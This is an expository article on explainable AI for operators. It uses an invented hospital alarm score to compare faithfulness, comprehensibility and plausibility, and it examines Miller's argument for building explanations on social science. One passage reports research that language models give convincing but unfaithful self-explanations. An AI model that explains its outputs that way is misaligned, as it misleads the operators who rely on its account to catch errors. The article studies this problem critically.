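# Explanations of AI decisions for human operators: comprehensibility, faithfulness and use

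## What an explanation is for, and three ways to judge it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into ways of showing people why an AI system produced a particular output. The need for such explanations predates the term. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, used rules that its makers had written by hand, and it could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Most modern models have no such rules to list. Training adjusts thousands or billions of internal numbers until the model fits its data, and nobody can read a reason directly off those numbers. Researchers call such a model a black box.

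*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists five purposes for explaining a black box: winning acceptance for the system, justifying a single decision, exposing faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it, improving the model, and helping everyone involved to learn. An explanation that serves one purpose can fail another. For example, a reassuring account may speed up adoption without exposing errors, which are an operator's main concern. An operator is a person who acts on, supervises or overrules an AI system's output as part of a task, such as a nurse who answers an automated alarm or a loan officer who can reverse a recommended refusal.

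### An invented alarm

In this invented example, which is small enough to check by hand, a hospital model scores patients for signs of deterioration and raises an alarm at 5 points or more. One of its inputs is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. A 75-year-old patient on ward B has high lactate and normal blood pressure.

| Condition | Points | This patient |
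|---|---|---|
| Lactate is high | 3 | 3 |
| Blood pressure is low | 2 | 0 |
| Lactate is high and the patient is on ward B | 2 | 2 |
| Age is over 70 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 6 |

When the alarm sounds, a nurse has to decide whether to go to the patient now. Suppose the screen can show only one of three explanations.

The first explanation is "lactate is high". This is true but incomplete. High lactate adds only 3 points, and the same patient on another ward would have scored 4 and not set off the alarm. A nurse who sees only this explanation could reasonably conclude that high lactate in a 75-year-old is always enough to set it off.

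The second is "blood pressure is falling". This is false here, although a clinician might well say it about a deteriorating patient. The reading was normal and added nothing to the score, and the model has no input for a trend.

The third is the complete formula. To use it, the nurse must check whether the patient meets four conditions, one of which depends on two facts at once, then add up the points and compare the total with the threshold. This is slow when an alarm is sounding, and a real model may have hundreds of inputs.

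### Judging the candidates

Comprehensibility is how well the intended reader can understand an explanation and draw correct conclusions from it. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls much the same property "meaningful" and notes that it changes as people gain experience with a system. The explanation "Lactate is high" is very easy to read, but it falls short on comprehensibility because it invites a wrong conclusion about patients on other wards.

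Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what made the model produce its output. An explanation can be faithful even when the output is wrong. If the patient turns out to be well, the formula still explains the false alarm exactly. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. "Lactate is high" is partly faithful, while "blood pressure is falling" is not faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that an explanation is an approximation and always loses some information, so the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for a given use.

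Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. It is not a merit in itself and can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be one where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's real reasoning.

An explanation is useful for decisions if operators decide better with it than without it. Even a clear and true explanation may not help. For example, a nurse who has just read the lactate result on the patient's chart gains nothing from seeing "lactate is high" on a second screen.

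Each property needs its own test. Asking readers whether an explanation is good measures its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that readers cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A test of faithfulness has to involve the model. For example, researchers can change the input that the explanation names and see whether the output changes. Comprehensibility has to be tested on readers, for example by asking them to predict what the model will do with the next patient. Usefulness has to be tested on operators doing their own job or something close to it.

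Better decisions do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users make better decisions because the odd highlights lead them to doubt the wrong answers, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) is stricter and requires a useful explanation to be both intelligible and faithful. The imagined system seems to refute this as a claim about measured performance, but the requirement is more defensible as advice to designers. The highlights help only as long as they match the model's mistakes, and users cannot tell when they stop doing so.

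Experiments on real models also show that an explanation can do well on one property and poorly on another. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) compared three ways of highlighting the text behind a prediction. Highlighting linked pairs of phrases did best on most measures, but one measure of faithfulness traded off against agreement with the passages human annotators marked. In a separate experiment, highlights with high faithfulness scores did not reliably show whether a language model had used the documents supplied to it.

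### The common forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its importance to the output. SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over every possible order. For the invented alarm, starting from a patient with none of the risk factors, SHAP gives 4 points to lactate, 1 to the ward, 1 to age and 0 to blood pressure. It splits the 2 points that need both lactate and ward B equally between them. A simpler method removes each feature from the complete case and records the drop in the score, which gives 5 points to lactate, 2 to the ward and 1 to age.

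Both calculations are correct, but they make different assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It also matters whether a method is explaining the score or the alarm. Both calculations give age a point, yet age can never change whether this alarm goes off. Without the age point, the possible scores are 0, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and adding one point moves none of them across the threshold.

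A heatmap shows a feature attribution for an image as coloured regions. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) includes two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. The colours show where the relevant pixels are, but not how the model used them.

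A surrogate is a simple model or rule fitted to imitate a complex model and used to explain it. LIME, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes, fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one case. A surrogate can match the model exactly in one neighbourhood and be wrong in another. The rule "alarm whenever lactate is high" matches the invented model for every possible patient on ward B, but fails on the other wards, where the alarm also requires low blood pressure.

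A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The same alarm can have several, such as "on another ward, this patient would not have set off the alarm" and "with normal lactate, this patient would not have set off the alarm". Whoever chooses which one to give can abuse that choice. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a lender tells a rejected applicant which income, job tenure and loan amount would have led to approval, but deliberately leaves out that a change of gender alone would have done so.

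Similar past cases are easy to follow, and non-technical users tend to prefer them. But Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparables XAI* that a past case that differs too much from the present one misrepresents how the model would treat the present case. For example, a past patient with high lactate and low blood pressure on ward A also set off the invented alarm, but for a different reason. To address this, Zhang and colleagues adapt a method from house valuation. They start from a comparable house, change its attributes step by step until it matches the house in question, and show how the model's price changes at each step. Their participants estimated values more accurately with these steps than with the unadjusted cases.

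The newest form of explanation is text written by a language model. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) describes systems that pass attribution scores to a language model, which can present them as a list of contributions or as a connected account of the reasons for the prediction. A language model can also explain its own answers, or show its reasoning trace, the intermediate text it writes before the final answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the training of these models favours convincing self-explanations over accurate ones. An explanation such as "Blood pressure is falling" may therefore convince an operator without being accurate.

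### Explaining a model afterwards, or using one that people can read

Most of these forms are post-hoc explanations, which a separate step produces after the model has given its output. The alternative is a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree or a point score. Phillips and colleagues call such models self-interpretable, because the model is its own explanation. The invented alarm is one of these, so its explanations are easy to check. Physicians have developed hundreds of real scoring systems of this type.

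Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards. A post-hoc explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so any explanation that cannot replace the model must be wrong somewhere. If explanations are right 90% of the time, the user does not know which 10% are wrong. Rudin also disputes the common objection that readable models are less accurate, using the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

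The COMPAS comparison is good evidence for tables of data with meaningful columns. It is much weaker evidence for images, where Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains. Nobody has a readable model that can do what a large language model does. Taking readability for granted is also risky. Researchers treated attention weights, numbers inside a language model that show how strongly it draws on each word, as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be tested like any other.

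Even where the claim holds, it settles only whether the explanation is faithful. The nurse with the full formula has a perfectly faithful explanation but still has to add up the points in time. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, reject a sharp line between the two kinds of model for a related reason. In their view, how explainable a model is depends on how effective its explanations are for its users.

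### Who needs which explanation

A developer debugging the alarm needs the whole formula, especially the term for ward B. The model may include that term because sicker patients go there, or because the ward's lactate analyser is faulty and the model has learned to compensate. The developer can spend days finding out. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) describes developers as having high technical knowledge and low domain knowledge, and operators such as doctors and bankers as the reverse.

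A person affected by a decision needs enough information to understand and challenge it. *Information That Matters* (2024) finds that current explanations rarely meet these people's needs, and European law now sets a minimum. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a judgment about an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the person affected must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be appropriate.

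Operators need an explanation that helps them decide whether and how to act (*Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, 2018), and they often need it within seconds. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) contrasts the bedside, where people must understand an explanation quickly, with scientific work, where they may be willing to spend hours on one. The operator's role also matters. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) distinguishes operators who validate every output before it takes effect from those who monitor a system and stop it if necessary.

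The computer scientist Tim Miller's argument that explanations must be designed for people applies especially to operators, and a design that looks sensible can still fail them. Dhar and colleagues suggest a ranked bar chart of SHAP values for a clinician who is alerted that a heart-failure patient is likely to be back in hospital within 30 days. Such a chart takes little computation and is quick to read. For the invented alarm, it would show lactate at 4, and the ward and age at 1 each. The nurse could not tell from it that moving the patient to another ward would have silenced the alarm, while taking ten years off the patient's age would have changed nothing.

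## Miller's argument that explanations must be designed for people

The software designer Alan Cooper, in *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, blamed confusing software on programmers who design for themselves. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) warned in *Explainable AI* that explanations were developing the same problem, because most AI researchers were building them for themselves rather than for the intended users.

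To check this, they went through the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They had not contributed to the list, so they could not have chosen papers to suit their case. One of its 23 papers was a survey of psychological research and five were off topic. Of the remaining 17, 11 cited no research on how people explain things, four cited some, and one built on it. They could not classify the last one because they could not find a work it cited. Three of the 17 were reviews or position papers with nothing to test. Of the other 14, four evaluated their methods with studies of people.

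Miller and colleagues call this a light scan, and 17 papers are too few to describe a field. In their paper-by-paper results, none of the four papers that tested with people cited any research on human explanation, though Miller and colleagues do not discuss this. One of the four introduced LIME, whose developers had run their own experiments to learn how people judge explanations. Miller and colleagues praise that work but doubt that many researchers could repeat it, so they advise everyone else to start from what social scientists already know.

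### The argument

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, set out to collect that knowledge. He surveyed more than 250 publications for the article, which a leading AI journal published in 2019. The argument has four premises:

1. Most researchers who build explanation methods rely on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good.
2. That intuition is a poor guide, because the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what lay users can do with an explanation.
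3. Philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists have studied for decades, and in philosophy for millennia, how people produce, select, present and judge explanations.
4. People bring the same habits and expectations to explanations that come from machines.

The conclusion is that the design of AI explanations should start from this research.

The third premise is hard to dispute. The argument depends most on the fourth, which has the least support. Miller cites a 1944 experiment in which people who watched triangles and a circle move on a screen described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. The experiment shows that people readily treat objects as agents, but not that a nurse will understand an alarm better if its explanation resembles one from a colleague. The argument is therefore stronger as advice about where to begin, which is how Miller mostly presents it, than as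 a guarantee that the resulting explanations will work.

Miller draws four main findings from the research. First, people ask why one thing happened instead of an alternative they have in mind, called the foil. They therefore want a contrastive explanation, which cites what differs between the two cases. Second, they select one or two of the many contributing causes, and their selection is biased. Third, they find causes more satisfying than probabilities or statistical patterns. Fourth, explaining is social, because the explainer adapts the explanation to what the other person seems to know already.

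An invented dialogue in the survey illustrates these findings. A user asks an image classifier why it labelled a picture as a spider rather than a beetle. The answer mentions the animal's eight legs and leaves out its eyes, wings and sting. The user then asks how the system knows that spiders have eight legs, and learns that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled as spiders. This is a statistical fact, but it also caused the model's behaviour. When the user objects that an octopus has eight legs too, the system answers that it classifies only arthropods.

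People's preference for causes can mislead them when a system is statistical. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit?" from "why am I not credit-worthy?". A model can predict an outcome well from a feature that does not cause it. In the invented hospital alarm, being on ward B helped to cause the alarm but may have done nothing to make the patient ill. If so, a nurse who is correctly told that the ward contributed to the alarm, and takes this to mean that it contributed to the illness, will draw a false medical conclusion.

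### Truth as a condition

The survey covers everyday explanations of particular decisions, and Miller accepts that applying its lessons will not always be feasible. Explanations need not be verbal, since a picture can also be brief and relevant. Miller and colleagues do not demand an experiment on people in every paper, and they accept less demanding substitutes, especially for methods in early development.

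Miller treats truth as necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient, so his argument does not justify pleasing falsehoods. His example is the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The explosion needed both a faulty seal and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seal explains it better because oxygen is present at every launch and the listener already knows that. The requirement of truth also fits two other parts of his survey. He defines explainable AI as revealing the underlying causes of a decision, and he adopts the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, which forbid saying what one believes to be false. By this standard, "blood pressure is falling" is a bad explanation of the invented alarm.

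Other passages conflict with this strict truth condition. A footnote extends it to facts that the listener merely considers likely, and a nurse might well consider falling blood pressure likely. Miller also suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to win trust or get people to act in some positive way. Explanations for operators should meet the strict condition, because part of an operator's job is to catch the system's mistakes, and a convincing account of a mistaken output makes that harder.

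The looser reading can lead to methods like the one in *TED* (2018), which reproduces the reasoning of a human expert in the field and does not try to probe the model's own. In support, the paper quotes a remark by Miller that simpler explanations, which people understand and accept, may be more useful for establishing trust. The quotation omits the end of the sentence in the Miller, Howe and Sonenberg paper, which adds the condition "if this is the primary goal of the explanation". Such a method may produce reasons that a clinician finds sensible, but it gives no assurance that the model used them.

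### Objections and replies

One weakness of Miller's argument is its assumption that identifying the causes of a decision is often the easiest part of explaining it, because the model makes them accessible. This is reasonable for a planning program with explicit goals and rules, but not for a large neural network, where finding the causes is itself a research problem. Miller proposes keeping a second, more abstract model purely for explanation, and concedes that it may only approximate the original. Rudin's objection to inexact explanations therefore applies to this surrogate.

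Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, show that a contrastive form is not enough either. The search for a counterfactual explanation minimises the distance d(x, x′) between the actual input x and a changed input x′, subject to f(x′) = y′, where f is the model and y′ is an output other than f(x). For a loan, the result might be that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have led to approval. For an image, the same calculation produces an adversarial example, a picture with tiny changes that make the model misclassify it. Browne and Swift cite experiments in which changing a single pixel was usually enough. "This pixel was grey and not white" answers a contrastive question, cites only one cause and is true of the model, but nobody learns anything from it. Browne and Swift conclude that the inputs an explanation mentions must mean something to the person, as income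 does. Single pixels lack that meaning, so for images and raw text someone first has to find meaningful features inside the network.

Another worry is that people are a doubtful model for honest explanation. Miller acknowledges that they explain to justify themselves, persuade and assign blame as well as to inform. In part of his reply, he distinguishes explanation from justification, which shows why a decision is good but need not describe how anyone reached it. He also expects users who distrust a system to distrust its explanations, and he draws on research that treats explaining as a kind of argument in which the explainer must be ready to defend each claim. In the hospital, that would mean letting the nurse challenge "lactate is high" and see the reading behind it.

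This reply works best when both sides want the same thing. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that develops a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it has good reason to give them helpful explanations. A bank that has refused a loan has a reason to give the customer an explanation that is hard to contest. Grice's rules describe cooperative conversation, so Miller's model suits the doctors much better than the bank's customer. Most operators are closer to the doctors, but a supplier whose contract depends on how often nurses act on its alarms would, like the bank, have a reason to persuade them.

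A machine built on Miller's findings could copy human biases. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018) lists 20 biases, heuristics and related effects that could lead people to misread the rules a model has learned. Psychologists have proposed remedies for most of them, but the review found no study of the problem in machine learning. Miller does recommend using some human preferences, namely those for explanations that are simple, general and consistent with what the listener already believes. He says a designer can either rank the likely causes by these criteria and show the top one or two, or let the criteria outweigh likelihood to gain trust.

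Only the first use is safe for operators, and even then designers need to account for people's preference for explanations that agree with what they already believe. Martens and colleagues describe a doctor who follows flawed advice because the explanation fits the doctor's own understanding, even though the model itself does not. In the invented alarm, the most useful cause to show might be the one a nurse would least expect, the 2 points for high lactate on ward B. Designers therefore need to know the biases to predict what readers will conclude, and can then choose whether to go along with those biases or correct for them.

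Experts may need something other than an everyday explanation. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) see simplified models as a teaching aid that trained professionals can use to learn what a complex system will do and, above all, how it might fail. They compare such a model to a do-it-yourself kit, with which practitioners can answer their own "what if" questions. A nurse could use such a kit in training, but not while responding to an alarm. Expertise in a field also does not make someone an expert on the model. The entomologists in Miller's spider example, like most operators, may be lay users of the model. Miller adds that people need fewer explanations as they get to know a system, so an explanation that appears unprompted with every decision may become a distraction.

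### Whether the field changed

The best-known recent count suggests that very few researchers acted on the call for testing. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large database of research. In 253 of these, the title or abstract contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user interview". They set aside 16 as off topic and read the other 237. Of those, 128 had tested an explanation with people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

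The figure is almost certainly too low. The search did not include the phrase "user study", one of the most common names for such a test, and it missed any study not mentioned in a paper's title or abstract. Suh and colleagues read none of the roughly 18,000 papers outside the 253, but they counted all of them as untested. They argue that even a tenfold error would only raise the share to 7%, but other counts are higher than that. They cite a 2023 survey by Nauta and colleagues, in which one in five of 300 papers had evaluated with users. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 11% of the papers included user studies and 56% included tests of faithfulness. In a sample of 25 answers, 88% matched the researchers' own.

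| Count | Papers examined | Share that tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, workshop reading list | 14 | 29% |
| Nauta and colleagues, leading AI conferences | 300 | about 20% |
| Suh and colleagues, Scopus database | 18,254 | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, machine-learning conferences | 617 | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, computer-vision conference, 2025 | 79 | 19% |
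| Moshkovitz and colleagues, language-processing conference, 2025 | 108 | 20% |

A fair estimate for the main AI conferences is therefore between one paper in ten and one in five. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out human-computer interaction conferences, where they say user studies are more common, so the share is probably higher there. The samples are too different to show a trend. The 2017 reading list has the highest share, but that figure rests on four papers. Suh and colleagues mistakenly report that none of the papers on that list tested with people.

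Some of the untested papers did not need a test because they aimed to study the inside of a network, not to help a user. The tests that were run varied in quality. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted as having run one, 13 did not say how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable, which measures plausibility at best. Other papers had experts help with the design but ran no test. Suh and colleagues consider this insufficient and cite earlier work in which experts greatly overestimated how well they understood methods they had helped to create. This somewhat supports Miller's second premise.

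Miller's ideas have spread more widely than the practice of testing explanations with people. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020) reports that many researchers had begun to assess their methods against his guidelines, and that Google's handbook for designers of AI products reflected some of the same insights. Suh and colleagues counted about 15 citations of the "inmates" paper in 2018–2019 and about 100 in 2023–2024. However, only 11 of the 253 papers in their sample cited it, and five of those 11 involved no testing with people.

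The social science itself has had less influence, even on researchers who run user studies. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, analysed 97 papers that had tested explanations with people and found that the papers drew on hardly any cognitive or social science. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) found that researchers also rarely began by asking users what they needed, and that most studies began with a research question instead.

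Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc methods, most of them academics. When asked why they had chosen a method, 53% said it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% said rigorous research supported it. Half had intended their explanations for experts in fields other than machine learning. Only 12% had run a user study to check whether the explanations were correct, and 44% had difficulty explaining the results to end users.

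## Choosing what to tell the operator

A designer who accepts Miller's argument still has to decide what the nurse's screen should show. The research Miller surveyed supports a five-step procedure. The designer finds the alternative the operator has in mind, selects among the causes, weighs simplicity against probability, cites causes instead of bare statistics, and fits the answer to what the operator already knows. To do this, the designer must already know what caused the output, which anyone can work out for the invented alarm from its table of points.

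### Find the foil

Someone who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", an example from Miller, may want to know why she did not leave the door closed, why she did not open the window, or why Michael did not open the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is an equally good reason to do that.

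In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton uses a famine in India to show that one event can need different explanations for different people. A peasant may blame the drought, which explains why the famine came this year and not in other years. An official of the World Health Organization may blame the government's failure to store enough food, which explains why the famine struck India and not other countries.

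Lipton's rule for such questions, the Difference Condition, is that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Suppose the nurse asks why the alarm went off for this patient rather than another. P is this patient's alarm, Q is an alarm for the other patient, which did not happen, and the history of not-Q is whatever kept the other patient's score below 5. The table compares the nurse's patient with two others, all aged 75 with normal blood pressure.

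| Patient | Ward | Lactate | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse's patient | B | High | 6 | Yes |
| First comparison | A | High | 4 | No |
| Second comparison | B | Normal | 1 | No |

If the nurse is comparing this patient with the one on ward A, the answer is the ward, because both patients have high lactate. If the comparison is with the other patient on ward B, the answer is high lactate, because both patients are on the same ward. Both answers are true, but a nurse who was thinking of the patient on ward A would learn nothing from "lactate is high".

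The explanation must cite a cause that is present in one case and absent from the other. An earlier rule from the philosopher David Lewis required only that the cited event caused the fact and would not have caused the foil. Lipton's counterexample is Smith, who developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, while Jones did not. If both men had syphilis, Smith's syphilis does not explain why only he developed paresis. Yet it passes Lewis's test, because Smith's infection could never have caused Jones's paresis. Similarly, one patient's high lactate could never set off another patient's alarm, but if both patients have high lactate, it does not explain why only one alarm went off.

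The comparison can also be between two times. If the nurse wants to know why the alarm went off now and not an hour ago, the answer is whatever changed in that hour. That is lactate if a new result has just come back, or the ward if the patient has just arrived from ward A with lactate already high.

Lipton leaves open what to say when the two cases differ in several relevant ways. A 75-year-old on ward A with normal lactate and normal blood pressure scores 1. Moving that patient to ward B would leave the score at 1, and raising the lactate alone would bring it only to 4, so an explanation that uses this patient for comparison has to cite both the ward and the lactate. Designers can avoid some of these cases by choosing a closer comparison. In a passage that Miller quotes, Lipton says that a contrastive question is sensible only if the fact and the foil have largely similar histories, so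 that the differences stand out.

A designer can explain a model's score for a patient by changing one input and having the model score the same patient again. This comparison can be closer than one between two people. Lipton argues that someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones fell ill often wants to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed well. Nobody can observe that, so Jones serves as a substitute.

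Operators often do not state their foil. The safest solution is to let them choose it, for example by tapping the patient they have in mind. Miller suggests using the normal case as a default. A glaucoma detection system, for example, would compare a patient who tested positive with typical people who did not. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a third approach for software agents, which are programs that choose their own actions. If the user names no foil, the method finds the actions the agent could have taken instead and cites every factor that matters for at least one of them. This avoids guessing the wrong foil but makes the explanation longer.

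### Select among the causes

Comparing an event with a foil rules out the causes that both cases share, but several may remain. Lewis describes a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car, none of which is *the* cause. Miller cites an analysis that found more than 20 events and 30 causes in a story of another fatal accident only a few paragraphs long. People still pick out one or two causes, and psychologists have identified some of the criteria they use.

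One criterion is abnormality. Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, proposed that people explain an event by whatever was unusual about it, given their knowledge of the world. This is why the faulty seal explains the Challenger explosion better than the oxygen does. According to earlier theories, people looked only for whatever varied with the event. To explain why John laughed at a comedian, they would ask whether other people laughed, whether John laughs at other comedians, and whether he had laughed at this one before. The paper's first experiment showed that background knowledge changes how informative people find such facts, and its second showed that these changes predict which causes people name.

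In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Miller describes, participants read about a Mr Jones who died in a road accident. In one version he had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left work early. Participants imagined themselves as his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "If only". They tended to undo the unusual detail in their version. Others, who imagined themselves as relatives of the teenager who had driven into him, more often undid something the teenager had done. The event people choose to undo therefore depends partly on whose position they take.

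For the alarm, the abnormality criterion selects lactate and leaves out the ward, because being on ward B is normal to a nurse who works there. Yet the ward is the cause that the nurse would least expect to affect the alarm. Designers should therefore ask what is abnormal about the model's behaviour as well as about the patient.

People also favour explanations that cite deliberate actions. Miller describes an experiment about an accident on an icy road, where the water came from someone spraying the road on purpose, someone spilling it, or a storm. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst. He suggests that designers could mark the inputs that record deliberate acts and give them priority. An explanation would then list a doctor's recent decision to stop a drug before the patient's temperature. This might make the explanation feel more natural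 but not more accurate, and a nurse may need the temperature more. When he wrote the survey, Miller knew of no study that had used such human biases to select among a model's causes.

A third criterion is necessity. Miller retells Lipton's example of a beetle species whose wings grow longer at certain temperatures if the beetle has either of two mutations. The temperature is a better explanation than the mutation a particular beetle has, because the other mutation would have had the same effect. The invented alarm has the same structure. It cannot go off without high lactate, because the highest possible score is then 3. With high lactate, either ward B or low blood pressure is enough to bring the score to 5. Necessity therefore favours lactate as the answer to a general question about why the alarm goes off.

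The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern treat necessity as a matter of degree. They define a cause's responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes to the case needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. If the outcome already depends on it, N is 0 and the responsibility is 1.

For the nurse's patient, removing either the high lactate or ward B stops the alarm, so each has a responsibility of 1. Suppose the same patient also has low blood pressure, which raises the score to 8. Without high lactate the score would fall to 3 and the alarm would stop, so lactate still has a responsibility of 1. Without ward B the score would be 6, and the alarm would still go off. The alarm depends on the ward only after one other change, to normal blood pressure, so N is 1 and the ward's responsibility is 1/2. By the same reasoning, low blood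 pressure gets 1/2. Age gets 0 for both patients, because no set of other changes would make the alarm depend on it.

This improves on listing points, which would give the ward 2 points and age 1 in both cases. There is also some evidence that the measure describes human judgement. In a study that Miller cites, teams counted triangles in pictures and then rated how responsible each player was for the team's result. The Chockler–Halpern measure predicted these ratings better than two simpler rules did. However, sharing out responsibility in a team differs from understanding an alarm. The measure also doesn't always settle the choice, since lactate and the ward tie for the original patient. The designer must then return to the foil, which Miller treats as the main basis on which people select.

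### Weigh simplicity against probability

When several explanations fit the facts, people tend to prefer the one with the fewest causes. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested this in 1993 with a story about Cheryl, who was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. One explanation was that she was pregnant. Another was that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a stomach virus. Participants rated pregnancy as both the better explanation and the more probable one.

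Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, pointed out that this does not prove a preference for simplicity, because one event is usually more probable than three together. If three independent events each had a 1 in 10 chance, the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000. Read and Marcus-Newhall had asked participants how probable each event was. For every story, the product of the estimates for the three separate causes was lower than the estimate for the single cause.

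To separate the two influences, Lombrozo invented diseases on the planet Zorg. An alien called Treda had sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease caused both symptoms, and two others caused one symptom each. When participants did not know how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

In the next experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50. In the most extreme version, the other two affected 610 and 620. If the diseases are independent, about 504 aliens would have both (610 × 620 ÷ 750), so the pair is about ten times as likely as the single disease. More than a third of participants still chose the single disease. In a third experiment, another 108 people watched screens of healthy and sick aliens instead of reading the totals, and the results were similar.

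| Likelihood of the single disease compared with the pair | Chose the single disease after reading totals | Chose the single disease after seeing cases |
|---|---|---|
| 15 times as likely | 94% | 96% |
| Nine-tenths as likely | 89% | 59% |
| Half as likely | 67% | 56% |
| One-tenth as likely | 39% | 41% |

As a group, participants who read the totals behaved as if the simpler explanation had started out about four times as likely as the other, and then adjusted reasonably well to the evidence. Poor arithmetic does not explain the bias, because the 69% who correctly worked out the chance of two things happening together in a separate problem were not significantly more likely than the rest to choose the pair.

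Choosing the simple explanation also seems to have distorted what people remembered. In the third experiment, the single disease affected just under 7% of the aliens. When the pair was twice as likely, people who still chose the single disease estimated on average that it affected 19%, compared with 8% among those who chose the pair. When the pair was ten times as likely, the estimates were 29% and 10%. The second difference was not statistically significant on its own, but the two together were. An operator who makes this error could overestimate how common a fault or an illness is in later cases.

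In the final experiment, Lombrozo reduced the preference for the single disease by doing the multiplication for people. The experiment used a version in which the pair was one and a half times as likely as the single disease. In the earlier experiment, 61% had chosen the single disease in this version. Only 17% chose it when the text added that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a much weaker effect, with 46% still choosing the single disease.

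The participants were students reasoning about imaginary diseases, and experienced clinicians may do better with real ones. The preference for simple explanations is also not universal. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, with 544 adults, tested three arrangements of causes and effects. It found that the preference was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects, as on Zorg. The preference was weaker in the second arrangement and reversed in the third. Extra detail can even make an explanation seem more likely. In a study that Miller describes, people judged it more likely that Fred went to a restaurant because he was hungry and had money in his pocket than because he was hungry. The first explanation cannot be more likely, because it includes the second.

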